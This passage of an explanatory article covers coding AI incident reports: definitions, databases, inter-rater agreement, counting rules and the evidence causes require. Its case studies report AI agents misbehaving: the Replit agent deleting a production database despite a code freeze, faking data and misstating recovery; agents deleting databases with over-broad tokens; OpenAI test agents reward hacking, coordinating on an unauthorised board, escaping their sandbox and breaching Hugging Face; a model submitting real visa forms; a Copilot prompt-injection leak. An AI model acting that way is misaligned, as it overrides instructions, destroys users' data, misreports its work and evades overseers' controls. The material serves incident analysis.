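# Coding free-text AI incident reports to find causes and trends

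## What it means to code an incident report

Coding an incident report means reading a written account of something that went wrong and attaching labels to it from a fixed list, so that an analyst can search, compare and count many such accounts. Aviation, rail, health care and workplace safety have coded their reports for decades. Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer subject for the method, and the raw material is mostly prose that nobody wrote with coding in mind: news articles, user complaints, company statements. Such prose tends to be good on outcomes and poor on causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reported failures of AI agents and observe that a report describes what went wrong but rarely the mechanism. (An agent is a program that lets a language model choose and use tools, such as a command line or a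 mailbox, and carry on from whatever comes back.)

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. He posted about the work almost daily, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows the posts. On 17 July he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used", and the next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then he found that the agent had deleted his production database, the one behind the live application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which no one may change the code, and according to SaaStr's own account he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The same account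 says the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands because it panicked at empty query results. It also said, wrongly, that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The next day Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, called this unacceptable and promised to separate the development and production databases automatically. He also promised a refund and, as NDTV quoted him, a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

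SaaStr names five things that went wrong. First, Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised; heise online's *Artificial intelligence* likewise describes a single database for preview, testing and production. Second, nothing in the product could enforce a freeze. Third, the agent gave false information about recovery. Fourth, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which Masad conceded, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Fifth, users could not plan with the agent without exposing their code to changes. The Stack points out, as SaaStr does not, that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature and that Lemkin seems to have believed the agent instead.

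The press had Lemkin's posts, his screenshots and Masad's reply, but no record of the agent at work. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, use the Replit deletion as one of their public examples and list what an investigator needs to reconstruct such a loss: prompts, retrieved context, model version, memory, tool calls, credentials and approvals. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) rebuilds the event from public reporting as four steps, marking the model's reasoning as opaque and using placeholders for the times.

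The one statement about that reasoning, that the agent panicked, deserves little weight because the agent generated it afterwards, when Lemkin was asking whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. The agent's answers about the same event also included the false claim about rollback. Smaller details are also uncertain. Gizmodo puts the deletion on day 8 of the experiment and Tom's Hardware puts Lemkin's discovery of it on day 9, though both may be right.

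### Reports, incidents and codes

Each article about the deletion is a *report*, one account of an event. The deletion itself is the *incident*, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* groups five reports of the deletion. They rely heavily on Lemkin's posts, so they are far from independent. The *narrative* is the free-text part of a report, as opposed to fields such as the date or company name.

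A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If Replit's platform had refused the agent's command, Lemkin's case would have been a near miss. Laws and databases draw the line between incidents and near misses in different places, and the line is hard to apply consistently even within one collection. In November 2026, *AIM*, an AI news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), listed an attempted fraud in Kastoria, Greece. Scammers used AI to imitate the voice of an elderly couple's daughter, but the mother noticed inconsistencies and the couple lost no money. AIM still classified the case as an incident, on the reasoning that attempted harm counts.

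A *code* is a label that a coder assigns to a narrative under a written rule. The *codebook* contains the rules, with examples of how to apply them, and a *taxonomy* is an organised list of the categories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a code for realised harm, which applies only when a real party suffered a real consequence. The Replit deletion meets this rule. In June 2025, a demonstration showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper describing it used the phrase "real-world exploit", but the code does not apply because nobody documented harm to a customer. Without the rule, two careful coders could have coded this case differently. The registry also has explicit values for facts that a source does not establish. These allow *abstention*, which means recording that the report supports no code instead of picking the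 most likely one.

A *contributing factor* is a condition or act that made the incident more likely or worse, and an incident usually has several. The five in the SaaStr incident affected different parts of it. The shared database put live data within the agent's reach during development. The missing documentation and the false answer about rollback endangered the recovery but did not contribute to the deletion.

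A *root cause* is a contributing factor at which an investigation stops because changing it should prevent a recurrence. SaaStr in effect stops at the shared database, arguing that separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely. But separate databases would not stop the agent from breaking the freeze, which it did again on 20 July, according to The Register. Anyone who regards the disobeyed instruction as the real failure will therefore stop somewhere else. Wang and colleagues settle such choices by coding the cause closest to the agent's decision when a report names several. This rule makes coding repeatable but discards the other causes.

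### What happened, what harm followed, and why

A code can answer any of three questions, and a label like "database failure" doesn't make clear which one it answers. The easiest question is usually what happened. In nearly every account of the Replit case, an agent deleted a production database during a freeze, though NDTV refers to a deleted code base.

Reports are less consistent about harm, because their accounts of it depend on when they were written and how their writers interpreted earlier reports. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", but the rollback recovered the data. heise online reports about 100 hours of lost working time, while SaaStr gives a very similar figure for the time Lemkin's team had spent building before the deletion. A coder who relies on the OECD entry for severity will overstate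 the harm, and relying on heise online may repeat a misreading.

The question of why an incident happened is the hardest of the three, and two later deletions show how little the answers to the other two help with it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) discusses them alongside the Replit case. At DataTalks.Club, in February 2026, a coding agent was helping to migrate infrastructure when it issued a command that destroys cloud resources. The agent relied on an out-of-date file about what existed, and the command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a staging task, found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. In both cases, the provider recovered the data from its own copies.

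The answers to the first two questions are almost the same for all three incidents. An agent deleted a production database, and the owner got the data back. But the reported causes are a shared database, a stale file and a token with too many permissions, and each needs a different fix. A broader code, such as "agent could write to production", would fit all three and show what they have in common. A software team choosing a fix needs the narrow codes, while someone asking whether agents hold too much authority needs the broad one, so a codebook that offers only one level of detail serves only one of these readers. The machine-assigned codes on Incident 1152 are broader still, and the closest to a cause is "lack of capability or robustness".

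### The main public collections

Most coding of AI incidents starts from one of three public collections.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers harms and near harms from deployed AI systems. Anyone may submit a report, and editors group the reports into numbered incidents. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incidents from May to July. By September, the incident numbers on the home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697, but these are serial numbers and don't give the total number of incidents. Editors also search for incidents themselves. Atherton, who edits the database, describes noticing reports of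 manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then working backwards through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents.

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is far larger and almost wholly automated. In mid-November 2026 it held about 19,051 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then discard unrelated events and sort the rest into incidents and hazards. Another model writes the title, summary and codes from three articles per event, chosen by the standing of the outlets. The monitor adds articles for up to four days after an event, and the OECD does not independently verify their contents. An entry can therefore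 reflect what was known in the first days of coverage, which could plausibly explain why the loss at Replit was recorded as "permanent".

AIAAIC is a manually curated collection that also draws on public sources. Its scope is wider, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. The comparison of collections by Kumar and colleagues gives AIAAIC's unit and coding fields but not its number of entries.

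The three overlap, so adding their sizes together would count some incidents more than once. For example, the Replit deletion appears as Incident 1152 in the AIID, dated 18 July 2025, as an OECD entry dated 19 July, and as record AIR-2025-0061 in Kumar and colleagues' smaller registry of 487 records on agents.

### Whether two coders agree

If the codes depend on who assigned them, a count of the codes is worth little. The usual check is to have two people code the same incidents independently and to measure their *inter-rater agreement*. The plain share of matching codes flatters them, because two coders who guessed would still match some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* takes this out:

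kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each coder says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the coders agreed only as often as they would by guessing at those rates.

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide for each whether a certain cause was present. Both say yes 40 times, both say no 40 times, and they differ 20 times, 10 in each direction. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder said yes to half the incidents, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both say no in another 0.25, for an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

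Now suppose the cause is rare. Both coders say yes twice, both say no 88 times, and they disagree ten times, with each coder alone saying yes in five of those. Observed agreement rises to 0.90. But each coder says yes only seven times, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87, and kappa is about 0.23.

| | Common cause | Rare cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 40 | 88 |
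| They differ | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The 88 incidents in which both coders easily ruled out the rare cause account for nearly all of the 0.90 agreement. Each coder would report seven incidents with that cause, but they would agree on only two of them. This matters for AI incidents because many of the causes worth finding are rare in any collection.

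Kappa also depends on how common a cause is, so a low value does not prove that the coders are poor. Suppose two coders each spot a cause in 90% of the incidents that have it, wrongly see it in 5% of those that do not, and make their errors independently. If half the incidents have the cause, their kappa will be about 0.72. If one in twenty has it, their kappa will be about 0.41. This makes kappas hard to compare between causes of very different frequency, so it helps to publish the table of the coders' yeses and noes beside each kappa.

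Some codes form an ordered scale, such as severity from none to catastrophic. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "minor" and "moderate" the same as one between "none" and "catastrophic". *Weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by the number of steps between the two codes, or by the square of that number, so a three-step disagreement counts three or nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

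Kappa requires coders who cannot see each other's labels. Wang and colleagues had language models from two vendors label each incident separately, and report kappas between 0.65 and 0.88. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records with the existing labels in view, so they publish no agreement figure. Independent coding also does not correct for a misleading report. Two coders who take the agent's talk of panic at face value will agree perfectly that panic caused the Replit deletion.

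## Deciding what to learn and what counts as one incident

Kappa measures how well two coders agree on the same list of incidents, so someone must first draw up that list. Which events belong on it, and where one event ends and the next begins, depends on what the analyst wants to learn. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the purpose of incident reports as unsettled. It separates analysis of a single incident from analysis across many, and analysis across many includes at least three tasks: finding recurring mechanisms, retrieving similar cases and tracking trends.

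### Four purposes

Explaining one event takes the most detail and no counting. The investigator wants the order of events, the model version, the agent's permissions and any recent change to them, and the people who could have stopped the incident. A field for "code freeze with no technical enforcement" would be useful for the Replit deletion even if it never applied to another incident.

To find recurring mechanisms, a coder needs fewer fields but has to fill them in consistently. The fields are the cause, which can be coded as "unknown", and the passage that supports it. Each separate occurrence of the mechanism counts as one incident, because forty accounts of a single occurrence don't show that the mechanism recurs.

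Coding for retrieval can be less strict. An engineer about to give an agent write access to a database wants to read about earlier cases. An irrelevant result wastes a minute of her time, but missing a relevant one may have much worse consequences. Records can therefore have many overlapping codes, including tentative ones, and a stray duplicate does little harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of that database that lets users look up incidents by a system's goals, methods and possible technical failures.

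Measuring trends requires only a few fields, but they must be recorded strictly. Each record needs a date and usually a severity, but the cause can be left blank. The analyst also needs some measure of exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Duplicate records are errors because they inflate the count. The rule for including events must stay the same from year to year, since a change in the rule can look just like a real change in incidents.

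A collection built for one of these purposes may be useless for another. For example, Kumar and colleagues intend their registry to be used for retrieving cases and checking which failures a safety test leaves out, but they rule out using it to estimate failure rates.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) puts early warning first among the aims of mandatory reporting, followed by accountability, quick corrective measures and public trust. An authority that wants early warning will accept an incomplete report within days, but such reports are poorly suited to studying causes.

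### Which events qualify

The OECD defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened, so the attempted fraud in Kastoria looks like a hazard, although the OECD filed it as an incident in its monitor.

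The EU AI Act leaves the plain word "incident" undefined and attaches duties only to a *serious incident*. Its list resembles the OECD's with a higher bar:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft guidance narrows this further. Property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, and an infringement of rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. The causal link may be indirect, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to give the wrong treatment. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and a likely link is enough. The definition excludes near misses.

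California's SB 53, which applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), uses the *critical safety incident* as its unit. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

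The AI Incident Database uses a much broader definition of an incident. Its editors accept an "alleged harm or near harm event", and one of their earliest entries is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. They record harm that has yet to occur separately as "issues", a category they planned to align with the OECD's hazards.

| Definition | Harm required | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | Actual harm, no minimum severity | No, these are hazards |
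| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death, serious harm or infringement of rights obligations | No |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Death, injury or catastrophic damage in three of four categories | Only some deception of the developer |
| AI Incident Database, incident | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes |

Under these rules, whether an event must be reported can depend on the jurisdiction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models when agents built on them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that California's law arguably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or whether the event demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. They object that a developer often cannot know such things before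 an investigation, which the report is supposed to trigger. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the same event was reportable in the EU, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, the EU's central supervisor. Anyone who pools official reports from several jurisdictions will therefore see differences that come from the statutes.

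There is no agreement on whether near misses should count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition, in line with the safety-science literature, and notes that no definition of an AI incident had won consensus by July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The argument against including them is mostly about workload. The Commission's draft defends its narrow reading as a way to filter out reports that call for no action. That is a fair point for an authority, but it carries less weight for someone studying mechanisms, because the same fault can end in harm or in a near miss depending on who happened to be watching. The practical approach is to include near misses and record in a separate field whether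 harm occurred, so that a count of harms can exclude them. The near misses will still be a poor sample because, as Kumar and colleagues observe, safeguards that hold are seldom reported.

### When the duties apply

California's reporting duty began on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but outsiders can hardly recode incidents from these summaries.

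The EU has two incident-reporting duties with different start dates. One has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in effect the most powerful models, to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, under the timetable in the European Union's *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024). These reports include near misses only as supporting data on a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

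The other duty, Article 73, concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law came into force a few days earlier. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide to its changes gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Pinsent Masons list incident reporting among the postponed duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, however, describes a postponement of chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which do not include Article 73. The discrepancy probably matters little in practice, because those sections contain the rules that make a system high-risk, and until they apply Article 73 covers almost no systems. Once they apply, providers will have 15 days to report an incident, 10 after a death, and 2 after a serious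 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

### Merging and splitting

Once an event qualifies as an incident, coders still have to decide how many incidents to count. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem for failures that recur or spread across many deployments of one model.

Paeth and colleagues, who had edited the AI Incident Database for years, describe cases with no natural boundary. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole affair, but one entry per family would be as defensible and would greatly increase any count of Dutch incidents.

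News coverage sometimes determines what counts as one incident. A deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, became its own incident because it received enough separate coverage. The editors learned of other Russian disinformation only through accounts of long campaigns, which lacked the details needed to separate individual acts. Some harms also have no identifiable victims. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, and the editors entered this as a single incident although it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm.

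For repeated failures, the database's editors proposed the *variant*, an incident with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. The idea is sensible, but it requires the editor to know the cause before anyone has coded it. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of crashes involving the same car model often lack the technical detail to tell them apart, though one car may have braked for no reason and another may have misread a sign. It seems safer to group such reports by the facts they contain, such as the product and the period, and to mark the common cause as provisional.

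Kumar and colleagues wrote down their rules for identifying duplicates. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. They then looked for pairs with the same identifier, a shared source or quotation, a matching vendor and date, or similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records; the registry would otherwise have been about 24% larger.

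To enter the registry, a candidate needs at least one source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team quarantined the 52 leads that failed this test and excluded them from all statistics. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the quotation proves only that somebody made the claim.

One record may stand for an event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A malware campaign with hundreds of infected files is one record. A vulnerability and its later exploitation also share a record, unless the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about realised harm. If criminals had later used the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw to rob a company, a report of the theft would justify a new record, but another article on the original demonstration would not. This rule keeps coders from later recording a laboratory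 finding as a real loss. Counting this way also makes records differ enormously in size, so the share of records in a category doesn't measure the share of people affected.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider reports a serious incident to the authority of each member state where it occurred, so one faulty update could produce separate reports in several countries. The amended Act reduces this somewhat, because the AI Office will receive some serious-incident reports itself (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

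### One faulty update, counted four ways

Suppose a company supplies twelve city councils with an AI system that decides on applications for housing benefit. An update makes the system treat a blank income field as a high income and refuse the application. In nine councils the refusals go out automatically, and 2,400 people lose a month's payment. In the other three, a clerk reads every refusal first and stops the wrong ones. The press publishes 30 articles, 24 of them about the largest city.

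| Unit | Count | Purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 30 | Explaining the event, as evidence |
| Victim | 2,400 | Tracking the amount of harm |
| Deployment | 9, or 12 with near misses | Tracking how often systems in use fail |
| Cause | 1 | Finding recurring mechanisms, retrieving the case |

The 30 articles are worth reading, but there is little point in counting them, because their number reflects press interest. The 24 about one city may all be based on the same council statement.

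The 2,400 victims belong in any account of how much harm AI does, but annual victim totals can vary widely from year to year. If the rest of the year brought 500 incidents with one victim each, this single update would account for 83% of the year's victims. A reader who saw only that total might think AI systems in general had become far more dangerous.

Counting deployments gives nine failures with harm among twelve installations, which is at least a crude rate. It also helps explain the event, because a clerk prevented the harm at the three councils without victims. Under the OECD's definition, those three are hazards. The other nine could be nine incidents or one, since the definition allows a "series of events". An editor at the AI Incident Database could enter the first council as an incident and the other eight as variants.

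A study of mechanisms should count the misread income field as one incident. Counting deployments would give it a score of nine and rank it above a fault that had struck eight unrelated companies, although only the fault at the eight companies is known to recur. One record is also best for retrieval, provided that it links to all twelve councils, so that someone searching for cases in which human review worked can find the three clerks.

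No single count serves all four purposes, so it helps to store the levels separately, with each article linked to a deployment, and each deployment linked to its number of victims and its cause. Kumar and colleagues do part of this by keeping the path from every candidate to its final record, which lets others undo a merger they disagree with. If a database stores only "one incident, 30 sources", recovering the nine councils requires rereading the articles, and even that may not identify all nine, because 24 of the 30 articles are about one city.

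## What a report must contain before its cause can be coded

Rereading the articles recovers only what their writers knew, and they often knew little about causes because the company that built or ran the system holds the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent had. They list the causes an investigator should consider and the records that could confirm them.

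### Three kinds of cause and the evidence for each

Ezell and colleagues' framework adapts methods from accident research that trace causes from an organisation's practices to one person's slip. They sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

*System factors* are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the *scaffolding* (the code that assembles the model's inputs, passes its commands to tools and checks its outputs). One bad system factor can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations, which the company attributed to a change in the system prompt. Anyone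 with the old prompt, the new prompt and the time of the change could check that explanation.

Causes in training are harder to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused this together. An outsider would need the training documentation and a log of changes between versions to form that hypothesis, and access to the model to test it.

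*Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across in a particular use. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when it reaches its limit on queries to the records. The customer would complain of bad advice, and only the tool's error messages would show the reason. An investigator also needs the user's request, copies of the pages or emails the agent read, and the permissions attached to each tool. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent found an access token with overly broad permissions, so an investigator would check those permissions first.

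*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent does, and they are the causes closest to the incident. An agent may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, make a bad choice or carry out an action incorrectly. For example, an agent adding payments to a website could overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring bills, build its own form for card details when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. A report that says only that the payments page failed would fit all four. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the record of the agent's actions and its *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Ezell and colleagues add that their terms imply no human-like mind, and that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that led to an action. Even so, a trace from the time of the event is better evidence than the Replit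 agent's later talk of panic.

| Suspected cause | Evidence that would confirm it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, feedback or method | Training documentation, log of changes between versions | Developer |
| System prompt | The prompt in force at the time, earlier versions | Developer or deployer |
| Scaffolding | Logs of each component, the code itself | Developer or deployer |
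| Unclear or conflicting task | User's prompt, read beside the system prompt | Deployer, user |
| Tools and permissions | Access rights, state of the tool before and after, error codes | Deployer, sometimes only the user |
| False or malicious information | Copies of what the agent read | Deployer |
| Cognitive error | Reasoning trace, responses and actions | Developer or deployer |

One incident can involve all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues used the public advisories on the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw to identify a candidate of each kind. The scaffolding neither filtered the malicious email nor blocked the leak. An attacker could place instructions where Copilot would read them. And Copilot either mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be coded as an error of understanding and the second as an error of decision-making.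 The advisories don't contain enough information to tell which happened, so a coder would have to guess.

The categories also overlap. An agent's reward function, for example, is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise filing such a factor under whichever category best helps to identify a fix, or under both. This advice suits investigators better than coders, because two coders with different fixes in mind will assign different codes. A codebook that uses the framework therefore needs its own rule for these cases.

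### How existing forms ask about causes

A reporting scheme can specify who reports to whom, and whether reporting is mandatory, without specifying what to ask about causes. None of the seven design dimensions in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers that question. Three proposals for what reports should contain each handle it differently.

The EU relies on open questions. The third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in 2025, calls for a developer to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". It also calls for a root cause analysis, including a description of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that helped produce them. Ezell and colleagues noted at the time that the EU had not described how to do this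 analysis or what information to base it on. Two developers could therefore end their analyses at quite different causes and both comply.

The emphasis on outputs could also skew the answers. In the Replit case, the harmful output was a command to delete a database. The agent may have generated it partly because of the empty query results and the disregarded freeze, but not because the database was shared. A developer could therefore answer the question about outputs in full and omit the shared database, which SaaStr considered the decisive factor, unless it came up in the chain of events.

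The OECD intends its common reporting framework as a benchmark for all countries and sectors. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework reuses the OECD's definition of an incident, which includes the phrase "development, use or malfunction". Those three terms work for deciding whether an event qualifies as an incident, but they make a poor list of causes. All three apply to the Replit incident, because Replit had developed the product with a single database, a customer was using it without realising this, and the agent malfunctioned by ignoring an instruction. Coding the report with those terms would not help an engineer choose a fix.

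The third proposal comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, a mandatory report would include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The proposal also covers near misses. These reports would give an independent coder evidence for assigning a cause without adopting the company's view. But the list does not include the company's own finding about the cause, which mattered more than the other evidence in the case of GPT-4o's flattery because only OpenAI could compare the versions. "Technical data" is also vague enough that a company could supply little more than a model's name.

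Fixed categories let an analyst count the answers as soon as they arrive, and a reporter who sees "tool permissions" on a list may think to check them. But a list contains only the causes its designers thought of. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents turned out to have been coordinating through a message board that nobody had authorised, and a form from the year before would probably not have had a category for that. Ezell and colleagues recommend a broad list of factors together with room for reporters to name new ones. It seems best to put the open question first, since a reporter who has just ticked "user error" is likely to write a narrative that fits. Either kind of answer may still contain too little detail. Aviation analysts can simply telephone the reporter, but AI reporting has no such remedy.

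When first reporting an incident, a reporter can usually state what happened and what harm is known so far. If they must also name a cause, they will supply the first plausible one, and a database that never collects the final report will keep it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later, which is sensible given its deadlines of 2 to 15 days. A detailed account can take longer than that. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 and published its detailed account 36 days later, on 26 August.

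### What the developers knew

Coders for the AI Incident Database had only public information when they attributed the offensive remarks of Luda, a Korean chatbot, to "distributional bias." Ezell and colleagues point out that with inside information, a coder might learn whether the instructions to human raters had produced biased feedback. If so, the developer could rewrite the instructions. Two disclosures from 2026 show on a larger scale the difference that inside information makes.

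Seen from outside, the breach of Hugging Face was an intrusion. In its first disclosure, OpenAI added that the agents had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. That is enough to code what happened and one contributing factor, the flaw, but it doesn't explain why the agents were attacking anyone.

The August publications reported much more. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the research organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on the message board. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board in an attempt to cheat on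 their evaluation, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses, among other things, *reward hacking* (earning a high score by exploiting the scoring), difficult tasks that offered no safe exit, and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests.

Some of this fits the Ezell framework. Training that encourages reward hacking is a system factor, and a task with no safe exit is a contextual one. But Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had also missed several warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Jackson and Ford, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May. The framework's detailed list of factors has no entry for an organisation's failure to act on a warning, which is neither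 a property of the agent nor an error the agent made. This omission is surprising because the aviation scheme Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has whole levels for supervision and organisational influences. Sidhu and colleagues come closer to covering it by asking companies to preserve records of oversight, approvals and escalation.

The visa forms are a simpler case because nobody was hurt. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official on what the department knew after Anthropic contacted it. An Anthropic model under test had submitted one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 in August through the department's public web form. The department processed none of them, and nobody had compromised its systems. A White House task force on AI called the incidents Anthropic had reported "unauthorized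 and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

The sequence of events that explains the forms came from the developer's side, and Hoefer (2026) retells it in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. A coder who had only the White House statement might well have chosen a code for deception. The sequence suggests a contextual factor, an unavailable tool, followed by a decision-making error. A coder would still need the prompt to determine whether the instructions were vague or the model disregarded them.

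The developer's account was incomplete too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for sensitive forms that the model submitted on real websites, but it withholds the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anyone coding the whole incident therefore had to combine the State Department's figures with the developer's sequence of events.

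Some incidents would never have been reported without records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Developers have an interest in how their failures look, so their inside information also needs checking. In the OpenAI case, outsiders examined the agents' behaviour, but the arrangement was voluntary and narrow in scope. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that such investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

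### Duties to keep and share evidence

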